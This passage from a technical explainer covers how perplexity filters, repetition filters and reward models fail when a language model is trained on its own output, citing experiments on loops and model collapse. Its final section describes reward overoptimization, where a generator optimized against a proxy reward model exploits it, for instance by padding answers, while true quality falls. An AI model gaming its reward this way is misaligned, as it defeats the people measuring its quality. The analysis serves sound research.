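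Perplexity filters favor bland text in the same way they favor repetitive text. In a handful of examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), scored with OLMo2-13B, a repetitive passage and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

### Scoring by the generator or by an outside model

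Developers can compute perplexity with the current generator or with an outside model that stays the same in every round. The choice determines how the filter behaves as the generator drifts.

Perplexity computed with the current generator measures how typical a text is of that generator. The average of −log pₜ(x) over the generator's own samples is its entropy, which measures how varied its output is. If the output becomes less varied, entropy falls and the average score improves, even if the texts are no better. A developer who tracks the pass rate at a fixed perplexity limit would see what looks like steady progress.

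Selection by this score also speeds up the narrowing. In the curation loop of Ferbach and colleagues, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the score. If r is the text's log-probability under the current generator, exp(r(x)) equals pₜ(x), and the next generator is proportional to pₜ(x)². Suppose a generator gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. Over three rounds, the probability of the more common answer rises to 69%, 84% and then 96%, whether or not it is correct.

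Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for correctness. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a broad class of transformers, the standard design for language models. If such a model predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the model predicts wrongly.

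A fixed outside model removes the automatic improvement, because the score of a given text no longer changes from round to round. But it still favors loops. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the average score of a generator G under an outside model R into two parts:

average of −log R(x) = H(G) + D(G‖R)

The score is the sum of H(G), the generator's entropy, and D(G‖R), its KL divergence from the outside model R. It can improve because the generator becomes more like R or because its output becomes less varied, and the total doesn't distinguish between the two. The score is also an average over the generator's texts, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. A generator that always writes R's single most probable text therefore gets the best possible score, better than a perfect copy of R would get.

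Repetitive loops can quickly dominate a generator's outputs when a fixed scorer curates its training data each round. Suppose the score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, each pick is made from many candidates, and the generator copies the selected data exactly. Each round then multiplies a text's probability by a factor proportional to 1/perplexity, so a loop with a perplexity of 1.9 gains about fivefold per round on ordinary text with a perplexity of 10. If loops start as one output in a thousand, they make up 42% of outputs after four rounds and 79% after five.

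Franca and Tong also built generators that involve no training. One lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list. Its output begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". It scored 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text and better than the 20.7 of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters. A version with 64 tokens scored 29.4 on a second benchmark, where real text scored 56.9.

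Researchers who evaluate generators by perplexity knew that loops score well. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), they responded by also reporting the variety of words within each output. The 400-token list is the same text every time, yet it passes that test too, with a variety score of 5.93 against 5.48 for real text. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) shows that a generator can get the best possible perplexity for a required level of word variety by repeating two fluent documents. *Open CDLM* (2026) similarly proves that, for texts of equal length, some generator with at most three different outputs can exactly match any other generator on both measures. These results concern the evaluation of models, but a filter that scores texts one at a time also cannot detect repetition across texts.

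### Low cutoffs, high cutoffs and middle bands

A high cutoff, which rejects text above a certain perplexity, removes noise but also short texts, rare words and unusual ideas, and it leaves the loops in. A low cutoff, which rejects text below a certain perplexity, removes long loops and boilerplate but also good text that the scoring model predicts easily. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Wikipedia passage containing the First Amendment to the US Constitution had a perplexity of 1.6 under Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta. The loop in the worked example had a perplexity of 1.9, so any low cutoff that removed the loop would also remove the passage.

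A middle band applies both cutoffs, on the reasoning that neither very predictable nor very unpredictable text teaches a model much. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) explains this in terms of the training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. On a repetitive sequence, the loss drops almost at once and then can barely fall further. On random noise, it never drops. Useful text produces a large, sustained decline.

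However, perplexity is an average, so a text can have a normal perplexity even if none of its passages are normal. If half the tokens are gibberish, each with probability 0.001, and the other half are a loop, each with probability 0.9, the perplexity is 33. The 400-token list would also fall within any reasonable perplexity range for real web text, and so would a fluent paragraph of false statements.

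Drift makes a perplexity band harder to set. If the current generator does the scoring and its output narrows, ordinary text moves towards the low cutoff, and a fixed band starts to reject it. Developers can avoid this by ranking each round's outputs by perplexity and keeping the middle third, but this can let loops through once they become common. If loops always have the lowest perplexity, the middle third contains none when they make up 20% of the outputs. When they make up half of the outputs, they fill half of the middle third, and when they reach two thirds, they fill all of it.

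### Perplexity tiers on OLMo-2

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity filtering on models much larger than those in most collapse experiments. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose public training data also let them measure perplexity on the original corpus. In each of three rounds, they had the model generate one billion tokens and then trained it on them. The model generated each text either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

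Without a filter, both models got slightly worse. The 7B model's average score on six standard tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 after three rounds, depending on the length of the prompt. The 13B model's average fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. When the 7B model wrote without a prompt, its largest drop was on Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, from 29.0 to 26.0. Perplexity on the original corpus rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the 7B model and from 9.6 to just over 10 for the 13B model. These losses are small compared with those in the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, where the output became gibberish.

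For the filtering test, the 7B model generated three billion tokens without a prompt. Nakamura and colleagues ranked the texts by perplexity under the same model, divided them into three tiers and trained a separate copy of the model on a billion tokens from each tier.

| Training text | Average test score | Perplexity on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
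| Unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
| Low-perplexity tier | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle tier | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| High-perplexity tier | 59.5 | 11.40 |

The middle tier scored best on the tests, which fits the argument for a band, but it only brought the model back to its starting score. On the original corpus, all three tiers did slightly worse than no filter. The differences are a few tenths of a point, and Nakamura and colleagues give no error bars, so the ranking of the tiers could be due to chance. They also tested the tiers for just one round, and only on the 7B model. The generator had not yet drifted at that point, so the experiment can't show how perplexity filtering behaves in later rounds.

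Nakamura and colleagues also trained the 7B model on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings, which raised its score to 60.6, so the training procedure does not explain the lack of improvement on synthetic text. The variety of the synthetic text, measured by how similar the documents were to each other, did not track the test scores either. Poor quality was a likelier cause. When GPT-4o compared texts that the 7B model had written without a prompt with documents from the original corpus, it preferred the synthetic text in 10.8% of cases in the first round and 1.4% in the third. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training depends on information that people build into the pipeline. A perplexity filter that uses the generator's own probabilities does not add such information.

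### Choosing answers and choosing questions

In two experiments by Feng and colleagues, selection by the generator's own perplexity failed when the task was predicting the eigenvalues of matrices but succeeded when the task was summarizing news.

For each matrix, they used beam search, which extends several probable answers in parallel, to produce up to 50 candidates. They then compared the accuracy of the best candidate with that of the lowest-perplexity candidate. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% of the true values.

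| Candidates | Best candidate correct | Lowest-perplexity candidate correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

Selecting by perplexity found none of the additional correct answers. A wider search finds answers with higher probability under the model, but these were no more accurate than its direct answer. With a 2% tolerance, the gap was smaller but still large, at 90.4% versus 65.9%.

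In the news experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 BBC articles with human-written summaries. This generator then wrote one summary for every article in the collection. The researchers kept the 12.5%, 25% or 50% of summaries with the lowest perplexity and trained a new copy of Llama-2 on them. The new model's summaries had more words in common with the human ones than the generator's did.

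Repeating the selection with a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than the generator, worked about as well as choosing at random. One test article reported that the International Monetary Fund had added the Chinese yuan to its basket of reserve currencies. The model trained on Llama-3's selection wrote only that 2015 had been a good year for China's currency, and the model trained without selection wrote much the same. The model trained on the generator's own selection reported the IMF's decision.

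The two tasks differ in what the filter can choose. In the eigenvalue task, every matrix stayed in the data, and the filter used perplexity to try to pick the correct answer for each one. In the news task, each article had only one summary, so the filter used perplexity to choose which articles to keep. Feng and colleagues argue that this let the new model learn from articles outside the generator's original training set, and that self-selection favored examples that were easy to learn.

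New articles can explain at most part of the gain, because random selection and Llama-3's selection drew on the same collection. The generator's confidence must also have indicated which articles it had summarized well. Llama-3's perplexity evidently did not, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its weaker correlation with Llama-2's output. An estimate of the breakdown point, computed before training, correctly ranked the selection methods. A more direct test of their explanation would have the generator write several summaries of each article, then choose among them by perplexity. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should disappear.

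The success also covers only one round. Keeping the articles that the generator summarizes most confidently changes the mix of topics, as in Sheen and Zhou's analysis. Repeating this selection would train the generator further on articles it already handles well, and its confidence would become a less reliable measure of quality after it had trained on its own most confident summaries.

### Training on the most surprising text

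If selecting low-perplexity text makes a generator narrower, developers could instead train it on the text with the highest perplexity. Gambetta and colleagues tested this policy. They gave Llama-2 7B the first 64 tokens of 1,000 human-written documents from Wikipedia, BBC news and abstracts of papers on language processing. In each of ten rounds, the model continued these openings for up to 64 more tokens and then trained on the results.

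Without selection, the model deteriorated fast. By the fifth round, it continued a text about a Bulgarian church by repeating "The church is a". When the three sources were combined, its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages fell by about 23% relative to the start. The decline was much steeper than in OLMo-2, perhaps because each round used five passes over only 1,000 short documents and a low sampling temperature, which makes the output less varied even before training.

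The surprise filter selected from a pool of 15,000 human documents and everything the model had written so far. In each round, the current model scored the whole pool and was then trained on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity. The model kept about as much variety as one trained on random human documents, chose sensible endings slightly more often and spread its next-token probabilities more evenly. Three other models gave similar results.

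Self-scoring helps in this design because when the generator starts to favor a phrase, the phrase becomes less surprising, and texts full of it become less likely to enter the next training set. For example, after training mostly on news, the model assigned news a lower perplexity, and the next selection contained more scientific abstracts. The filter also rarely chose text from the latest round, because that text was the most predictable to the model.

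The main weakness of the evidence is that nearly all the selected documents were human-written. The experiment therefore shows that high perplexity can identify human text in a mixed pool without labels, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about a pool that contains only the generator's output. Gambetta and colleagues compared their filter with random human documents, random model-written documents and the documents with the most varied wording, but not with a random sample of the same pool, more than half of which was human text.

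In a separate test closer to that case, 10,000 documents written by the original Llama-2 were divided into ten groups by perplexity, and a copy of the model was fine-tuned on each group. The higher the group's perplexity, the less the model's probabilities became concentrated on a few tokens. But this measure is close to the selection criterion, since training on surprising text almost automatically makes a model less certain. The test also lasted only one round, and half of each document was a human-written opening. When Nakamura and colleagues trained on purely model-written text, the high-perplexity tier scored no better than unfiltered text on the six tests.

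The pool also contained no noise. Random characters would have the highest perplexity, so the policy would select them first. Gambetta and colleagues suggest an upper limit on perplexity, which brings back the difficulties of a band. Such a limit would matter with a drifting generator, because degenerate output can be extremely improbable as well as extremely predictable. At the strongest settings in Pletenev's experiment, perplexity rose to thousands of times its normal level. Selecting for high perplexity also doesn't protect against errors in tasks with right and wrong answers, since the most surprising answer to 7 + 5 is probably not 12.

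Su and colleagues propose measuring how much a model's surprise at a text declines as it learns, rather than how surprising the text is. This criterion excludes both noise and loops. They trained a generator to write data for another model and rewarded it according to how far that model's loss fell on its recent training data. Loops soon bring no reward because the model has nothing more to learn from them, and noise brings none because it doesn't lower the loss. The resulting data improved the model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, more than data from a generator that stayed fixed. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the generator can also be rewarded for consistent errors, which a model can learn just as it learns facts.

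## What do repetition filters miss?

Text that repeats itself can get a better perplexity score than good prose, so developers usually add a filter that counts repetition directly. These filters take little compute and need no language model. They catch a sentence repeated many times word for word. But most of them examine one text at a time and count only exact matches, so a generator can repeat an idea in new words, or write much the same thing in every text, with little effect on the count.

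### Counting repetition

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. The measure distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams, and rep-n is its complement:

rep-n = 1 − (different n-grams) / (all n-grams)

Suppose a generator writes "I will check the sum again" four times in a row. The text has 24 words and 23 two-word sequences, of which six are distinct. Distinct-2 is therefore 6/23, or 0.26, and rep-2 is 0.74.

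Other filters measure the share of lines that occur more than once in a document, or the share of the text taken up by its most frequent n-gram. Others use the compression ratio, which is a text's size divided by its size after compression. A program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so loops shrink to almost nothing. But gzip only looks back 32 kilobytes, so it doesn't detect repeats further apart.

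The best-known limits on repetition come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind trained in 2020. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, lists excessive repetition of words as one reason to reject a web page. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) restates the limits and gives two reasons for them: very repetitive pages contain little information, and models trained on them may generate the same words over and over. Other pipelines set different limits, including the one for *The German Commons* (2025), a collection of openly licensed German text.

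| Maximum share of the text | Gopher rules | German Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent two-word sequence | 20% | 7% |
| Most frequent three-word sequence | 18% | 10% |
| Most frequent four-word sequence | 16% | 13% |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 15% | 39% |
| Repeated ten-word sequences | 10% | 37% |

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) includes a variant with a limit of only 3% for ten-word sequences. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes an English web corpus of 15 trillion tokens that uses the Gopher limits but lowers the one on the share of characters in duplicated lines from 20% to 10%. Its developers found this value by comparing better and worse collections of web text, then confirmed it by training small models. Together with two other new rules, the lower limit removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. These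 results are good evidence for web pages but weak evidence for the output of a generator, and weaker still for a generator that changes every round.

A repetition limit tuned on one set of examples can fail on another, even without drift. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff with BREAD* (2023) tests repetition measures on labelled examples by F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On one set, distinct-n scored 82.0 when it counted single characters and 90.7 when it counted sequences of nine. On a noisier set, it never scored above 80. Another measure scored 87.5 on the noisy examples used to tune it, but only 64.1 on the test examples.

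### Loops below the limit

Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues used a repetition filter on model-written text for *BhashaKritika* (2025), a synthetic corpus of 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. They accepted texts of 100 to 2,500 words and rejected any with a six-word repetition score above 0.3.

If that score is rep-6, a text can contain an obvious loop and still pass. For example, an answer of 205 words might end with the same ten-word sentence seven times in a row. It has 200 six-word sequences, and 55 of them are repeats, so the score is 0.275. Replacing ten other words with an eighth copy would raise the score to 0.325. In a text of 2,500 words, the sentence could appear 76 times in a row and the text would still pass. The Gopher limit on ten-word sequences, as the Japanese paper states it, would reject the 205-word answer at the third copy.

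Although the loop makes up a third of its words, the answer with seven copies passes the BhashaKritika limit and enters the training data just as an answer with no copies would.

The repetition filter discarded 0.34% of the corpus overall, but the rate ranged from 0.02% for Hindi to 18.93% for Gujarati. The pipeline also had a perplexity filter with a high cutoff, which discarded 0.22% of the Gujarati texts. If both rates refer to the same texts, at least 98% of the repetitive ones had perplexity below the cutoff. This is expected, because the scoring model that Manoj and colleagues used considers only the four preceding tokens, so a repeated sentence scores about the same as a single copy.

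### Why models loop

In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Xu, Liu and colleagues studied how one repetition leads to another. They gave a 750-million-parameter model sentences repeated up to 100 times and tracked the probability of each word. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words, and further copies raised it again until it levelled off. The effect appeared even with sentences of random words, but it was stronger for sentences that had a high probability from the start, as a generator's own sentences usually do. Human writers rarely repeat a sentence consecutively, and such repeats make up only 0.02% of the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used.

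Researchers reduced a model's repetition by training it on artificial loops and penalising it unless each copy became less probable than the one before. Perplexity did not get worse. The experiment suggests that looping depends on what a model learns about repeated text in training, and that loops which pass a filter train the model to repeat itself.

Looping became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family in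 37%. Sampling tokens more randomly largely removed the loops. Harder problems caused more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones.

That model had learned from the output of a larger one, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30% of its responses overall, and the teacher in 4%. A perfect student would have looped no more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. In self-training, the teacher is the previous version of the same model. That probably makes the gap smaller, but there is no reason to expect it to disappear.

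One experiment shows how a model can get stuck in a loop when it can't tell which step is correct. Small models were trained from scratch to find a path through a graph. At a fork with five branches, the example walks took the correct branch 70% of the time and returned to the start 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell which branch was correct would be expected to split the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%, so returning to the start became the most probable single move. A model that always made the most probable move kept going back and reached the goal in only 5% of cases, although guessing a branch would have succeeded in 20%.

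In another version, the examples took all five branches equally often, so there was nothing difficult to learn. The model still developed slight preferences and kept them, ranking the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits to the fork. Its accuracy was 44% with the most probable moves and about 99% with random sampling. A filter that removes bad examples could not have prevented this, because the examples contained no errors. Changing the mix of examples so that the walks slightly favoured unvisited branches eliminated the loops.

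Pipis and colleagues also tested the effect of a few loops in the training data. They replaced one example in a thousand with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the fork. Early in a walk, the model behaved almost as before, but once it had gone back several times, the probability of going back again climbed towards 100%. Without these examples, that probability stayed roughly constant.

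If 5% of a generator's outputs are loops, a filter that catches 98% of them and accepts everything else still lets through about one loop in every thousand accepted texts. That proportion was enough to affect the graph models, but it may not be enough to affect a large language model, since the graph models had only 85 million parameters and a very simple task. Still, the graph result is a reason to measure a repetition filter by the number of loops it leaves behind as well as the share it removes.

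The strongest models of 2025 also looped on some tasks. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduced 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long divisions, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model looped most often, on 62% of them. In their reasoning modes, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3%. Neither looped on the contest problems used for comparison.

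### Loops in different words

Duan and colleagues found that models often start repeating content before they repeat themselves word for word. They sorted the model's internal states for each sentence into 200 groups. Some time before the first exact repetition, the sequence began to cycle through the same few groups. The sentences in this phase had different wording but nearly the same content. Pipis and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model repeatedly worked out the same fact about pairs of letters and only later got stuck repeating a single statement.

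An n-gram filter detects only the later phase, when the wording repeats. If the response reaches its length limit before then, or the model leaves the loop and gives an answer, the circular reasoning can pass as ordinary text. Duan and colleagues could predict many loops from changes in the model's internal states, but a filter that is given only the finished text can't use those changes.

A little rewording can defeat an exact count. Suppose a generator writes a ten-word sentence 20 times, with a new fifth and tenth word each time. At most four unchanged words appear in a row, so the text contains no repeated five-word sequence and its rep-6 is zero. The most frequent two-, three- and four-word sequences each make up about 10% of the total, which is within all the Gopher limits, but the German Commons limit of 7% for two-word sequences would reject the text.

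Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) gives a real example of repetition changing form. Zhang applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta. The model answered harmful questions, criticised its answers according to written principles, revised them and trained on 10,000 of the revisions. GPT-4o then compared pairs of the new model's answers, and Zhang used 5,000 of these comparisons for preference training. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%, and the helpfulness score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The final model also ended some answers by repeating its polite closing sentences again and again.

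Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. On this account, the model learned to repeat in general and began repeating whole sentences. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Zhang did not repeat the training without the emojis, and the preference training may have contributed. Although the run had no repetition filter, it shows why a rule that targets the defect in one round's data may not fit the next round's output, since a filter that deletes repeated emojis would not have removed the repeated sentences.

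A general n-gram filter might have missed these endings too. Zhang prints three rounds of one such ending, each containing an invitation to ask more questions, an offer of help and a wish for a great day, with small changes each time. Without punctuation and smileys, the passage has 58 words and a rep-6 of 0.32. Three exact copies of its second round would score 0.63. If the passage followed a 150-word answer with no repetition of its own, the whole text would score only 0.08, far below the BhashaKritika limit.

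Some filters remove lines that are nearly identical. The pipeline in *MAP-Neo* (2024) deletes a line if the number of single-character edits needed to turn it into an earlier line is less than a tenth of the shorter line's length. This catches typing errors and changed numbers. But Zhang's model offered to answer further "questions" in one round and further "inquiries" in the next. Changing one word into the other takes seven edits, and the limit for a sentence of that length is about five, so the filter would keep both sentences.

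### Cleaning the data with a stronger model

*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later course project also by Xue Zhang, tried to prevent the repetition by cleaning the data. GPT-4o-mini edited about 22,000 texts instead of rejecting the bad ones. It was instructed to reduce loops and repeated closings to a single copy, remove emojis and cut off unfinished sentences, without changing the meaning or turning a refusal into an answer. It cleaned the revisions before the first stage of training and the pairs of answers before the second, since a model trained on clean revisions can still produce repetitive answers.

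A language model can recognise a reworded closing that an n-gram count would miss, so the approach is promising. But the project did not isolate the effect of the cleaning, because it had no parallel run on uncleaned data and its preference training used 9,844 pairs instead of 5,000. Zhang defined suitable tests, including rep-n, distinct-n and the share of answers that end in a repeated sentence or four-word sequence, but had not yet run them on the new model.

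The claim that the new model is free of collapse therefore rests on the training curves. The model's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones rose from 32% to 68%, and the entropy of its predictions fell only slightly, from 1.20 to 1.14. These figures describe how the model scores texts it is given, but looping occurs when it writes freely. Zhang notes that the curves resemble the healthy part of the first run's curves, and the model from that run did repeat itself.

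### Texts that resemble each other

Reducing repeated closings to one copy within each answer does not remove repetition across answers. If 10,000 answers each wish the user a great day once, no single answer is repetitive, but a generator trained on them will learn to end every answer that way.

In the sample texts that Manoj and colleagues print, a children's story in Hindi, a moral tale in Marathi and a forum post in Punjabi each begin with some version of "Okay, here is the story". Their prompts ban several stock openings, such as "Once upon a time", but not this one. Three hand-picked samples can't show how common the phrase is in the corpus, but they do show how a chatbot habit can enter training data without affecting any repetition score. Comparing the texts word by word wouldn't reveal it either, because they are in different languages.

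Within one language, developers can look for near-copies with a method called MinHash, which estimates the share of n-grams that two documents have in common. FineWeb's version uses five-word sequences and computes 112 short codes for each document, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight codes agree in any group. If s is the share of sequences in common, the probability of this is

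1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 77% for s = 0.75 but only 5% for s = 0.5. FineWeb also merges documents that are linked through a third one, which helps to find large families of copies.

This method can miss sentence templates completely. In the template "The town of X lies on the Y and is famous for Z", X, Y and Z are single words, and the longest fixed part, "and is famous for", has four words. Two documents that each consist of a hundred such sentences about different places share no five-word sequence, so their estimated similarity is zero. Detecting the template would require comparing grammatical patterns, for example by replacing each word with its part of speech before counting.

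Counting phrases across the whole data set instead of within each text would reveal openings and closings that many texts share. However, distinct-n tends to fall as a collection grows because common phrases recur, so a developer can only use it to compare collections of similar size. Low variety also doesn't always predict a worse model, as experiments by Nakamura and colleagues showed.

### Good text that repeats itself

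Xu and colleagues point out that some repetition is necessary. Names, technical terms and set phrases recur in any long document, and a model has to learn to copy them. Lists, tables and program code repeat even more, because they put different content into the same form.

A multiplication table for seven, with ten lines such as "7 times 2 is 14", has 50 words and 49 two-word sequences. The sequence "7 times" accounts for ten of them, or 20.4%. The Gopher limit is 20%, so the filter rejects the table even though it has no errors. Layout rules can also reject good text. FineWeb rejects documents in which at least two thirds of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, as they are in many lists and poems. It also adopts an older rule that removes any page with a curly bracket, a character found in most programs.

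Careful reasoning is harder to filter because checking a result means repeating earlier steps. In the basic version of the path-finding task that Pipis and colleagues designed, only 17% of walks reach the goal without returning to the start. A filter that rejected every walk with a restart would discard 83% of the correct examples and leave none that show how to recover. In real reasoning models, words such as "Wait" and "But" often introduce a useful correction, yet Duan and colleagues found that they also become unusually frequent just before a loop.

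Removing duplicates can lower the average quality of the text that remains. FineWeb's developers first removed duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots of the web, which eliminated about 90% of the text in the oldest ones. They then trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, after removing duplicates within the removed text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, which had few copies elsewhere. The developers therefore decided to remove duplicates only within each snapshot.

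In repeated training, wrongly rejecting good text also increases the share of outputs containing repetition that the filter misses. Suppose reworded loops start as 1% of a generator's outputs and always pass the filter, while 10% of the good outputs are rejected because they contain lists or code. If each new generator copies the accepted data exactly, the loops make up 2.8% of the outputs after ten rounds and 7.7% after twenty. A stricter repetition limit would speed up this growth if it mainly removed more good text.

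## How does a reward model lose accuracy on the model trained against it?

A repetition filter doesn't measure helpfulness, so developers who want to select for it usually train a reward model on comparisons between answers. Those answers typically come from the generator before its first round of self-training, so the reward model's scores become less reliable as the generator drifts.

### From comparisons to scores

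The reward model, a network usually adapted from a language model, gives each answer x a score r(x). The standard link between these scores and the choices in the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log P over the choices in the data. A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the network puts the winner three points ahead, but 3.05 if it puts the loser three points ahead.

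The reward model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt leaves them unchanged. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore don't determine whether a score of 2 on one prompt means the same as a score of 2 on another.

### Cutoffs, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to filter by score is to accept every answer above a cutoff. But if scores on different prompts aren't comparable, a shared cutoff may reject every answer to some prompts for no good reason. Best-of-n selection, which draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, avoids this problem. Developers can also use the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

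For best-of-n, the KL divergence of the selected answers from the generator has a simple formula, provided there are no ties. An answer that outscores a share u of the generator's answers becomes n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable after selection. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. A cutoff that keeps only the top sixteenth of answers has a larger divergence, 2.77, because it rejects every mediocre answer, while best-of-16 keeps one whenever all 16 candidates are mediocre.

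The divergence grows slowly with n, so a single round of best-of-n can't move a generator very far, but repeated rounds can. If each new generator reproduces the selected answers exactly, four rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as one round of best-of-65,536, with a divergence of about 10.

### The gold-model experiments

Measuring how quality changes during training takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimized a generator against a proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

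The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. This later stage is *overoptimization*. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the strength of the decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the zero point, the optimized generator is worse than the original. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

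Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random error in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, each two-point gain in proxy score brings a one-point gain in gold score.

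Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, the longer answer may be the better one in every original comparison. Optimization then makes answers much longer, and their scores keep rising even after extra length stops improving them. In the covariance formula, score and quality have become negatively related among the answers the generator now writes.

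These experiments used GPT-3-era models, but the general pattern has held up since. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites later work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### How far a given set of comparisons can take a generator

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple selection problem. Each possible answer has an independent true score from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the answers are suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true score is at most

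σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit on K applies because a generator that stays close to its starting point can't favor the best answers very strongly. The limit on M applies because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. The best of N normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so covering more answers raises the limit very slowly.

According to this formula, the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Doubling M adds about 0.69 to the divergence, roughly enough to double n in best-of-n selection. The gain in quality grows more slowly. If it were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

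Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well. For the larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage when the labels had no noise.

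The good fit is surprising because the theory leaves out most of what a real reward model does. It assumes that true scores are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas a neural network generalizes from one answer to similar ones. The theory also assumes the best possible use of the comparisons, so it predicts that quality will level off rather than fall. The experiments tested selection from a fixed pool of answers, without training a generator.

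### Why unlimited data from the first generator isn't enough

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that when the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, collecting many more comparisons from the original generator generally doesn't solve the problem, even if M is the bottleneck.

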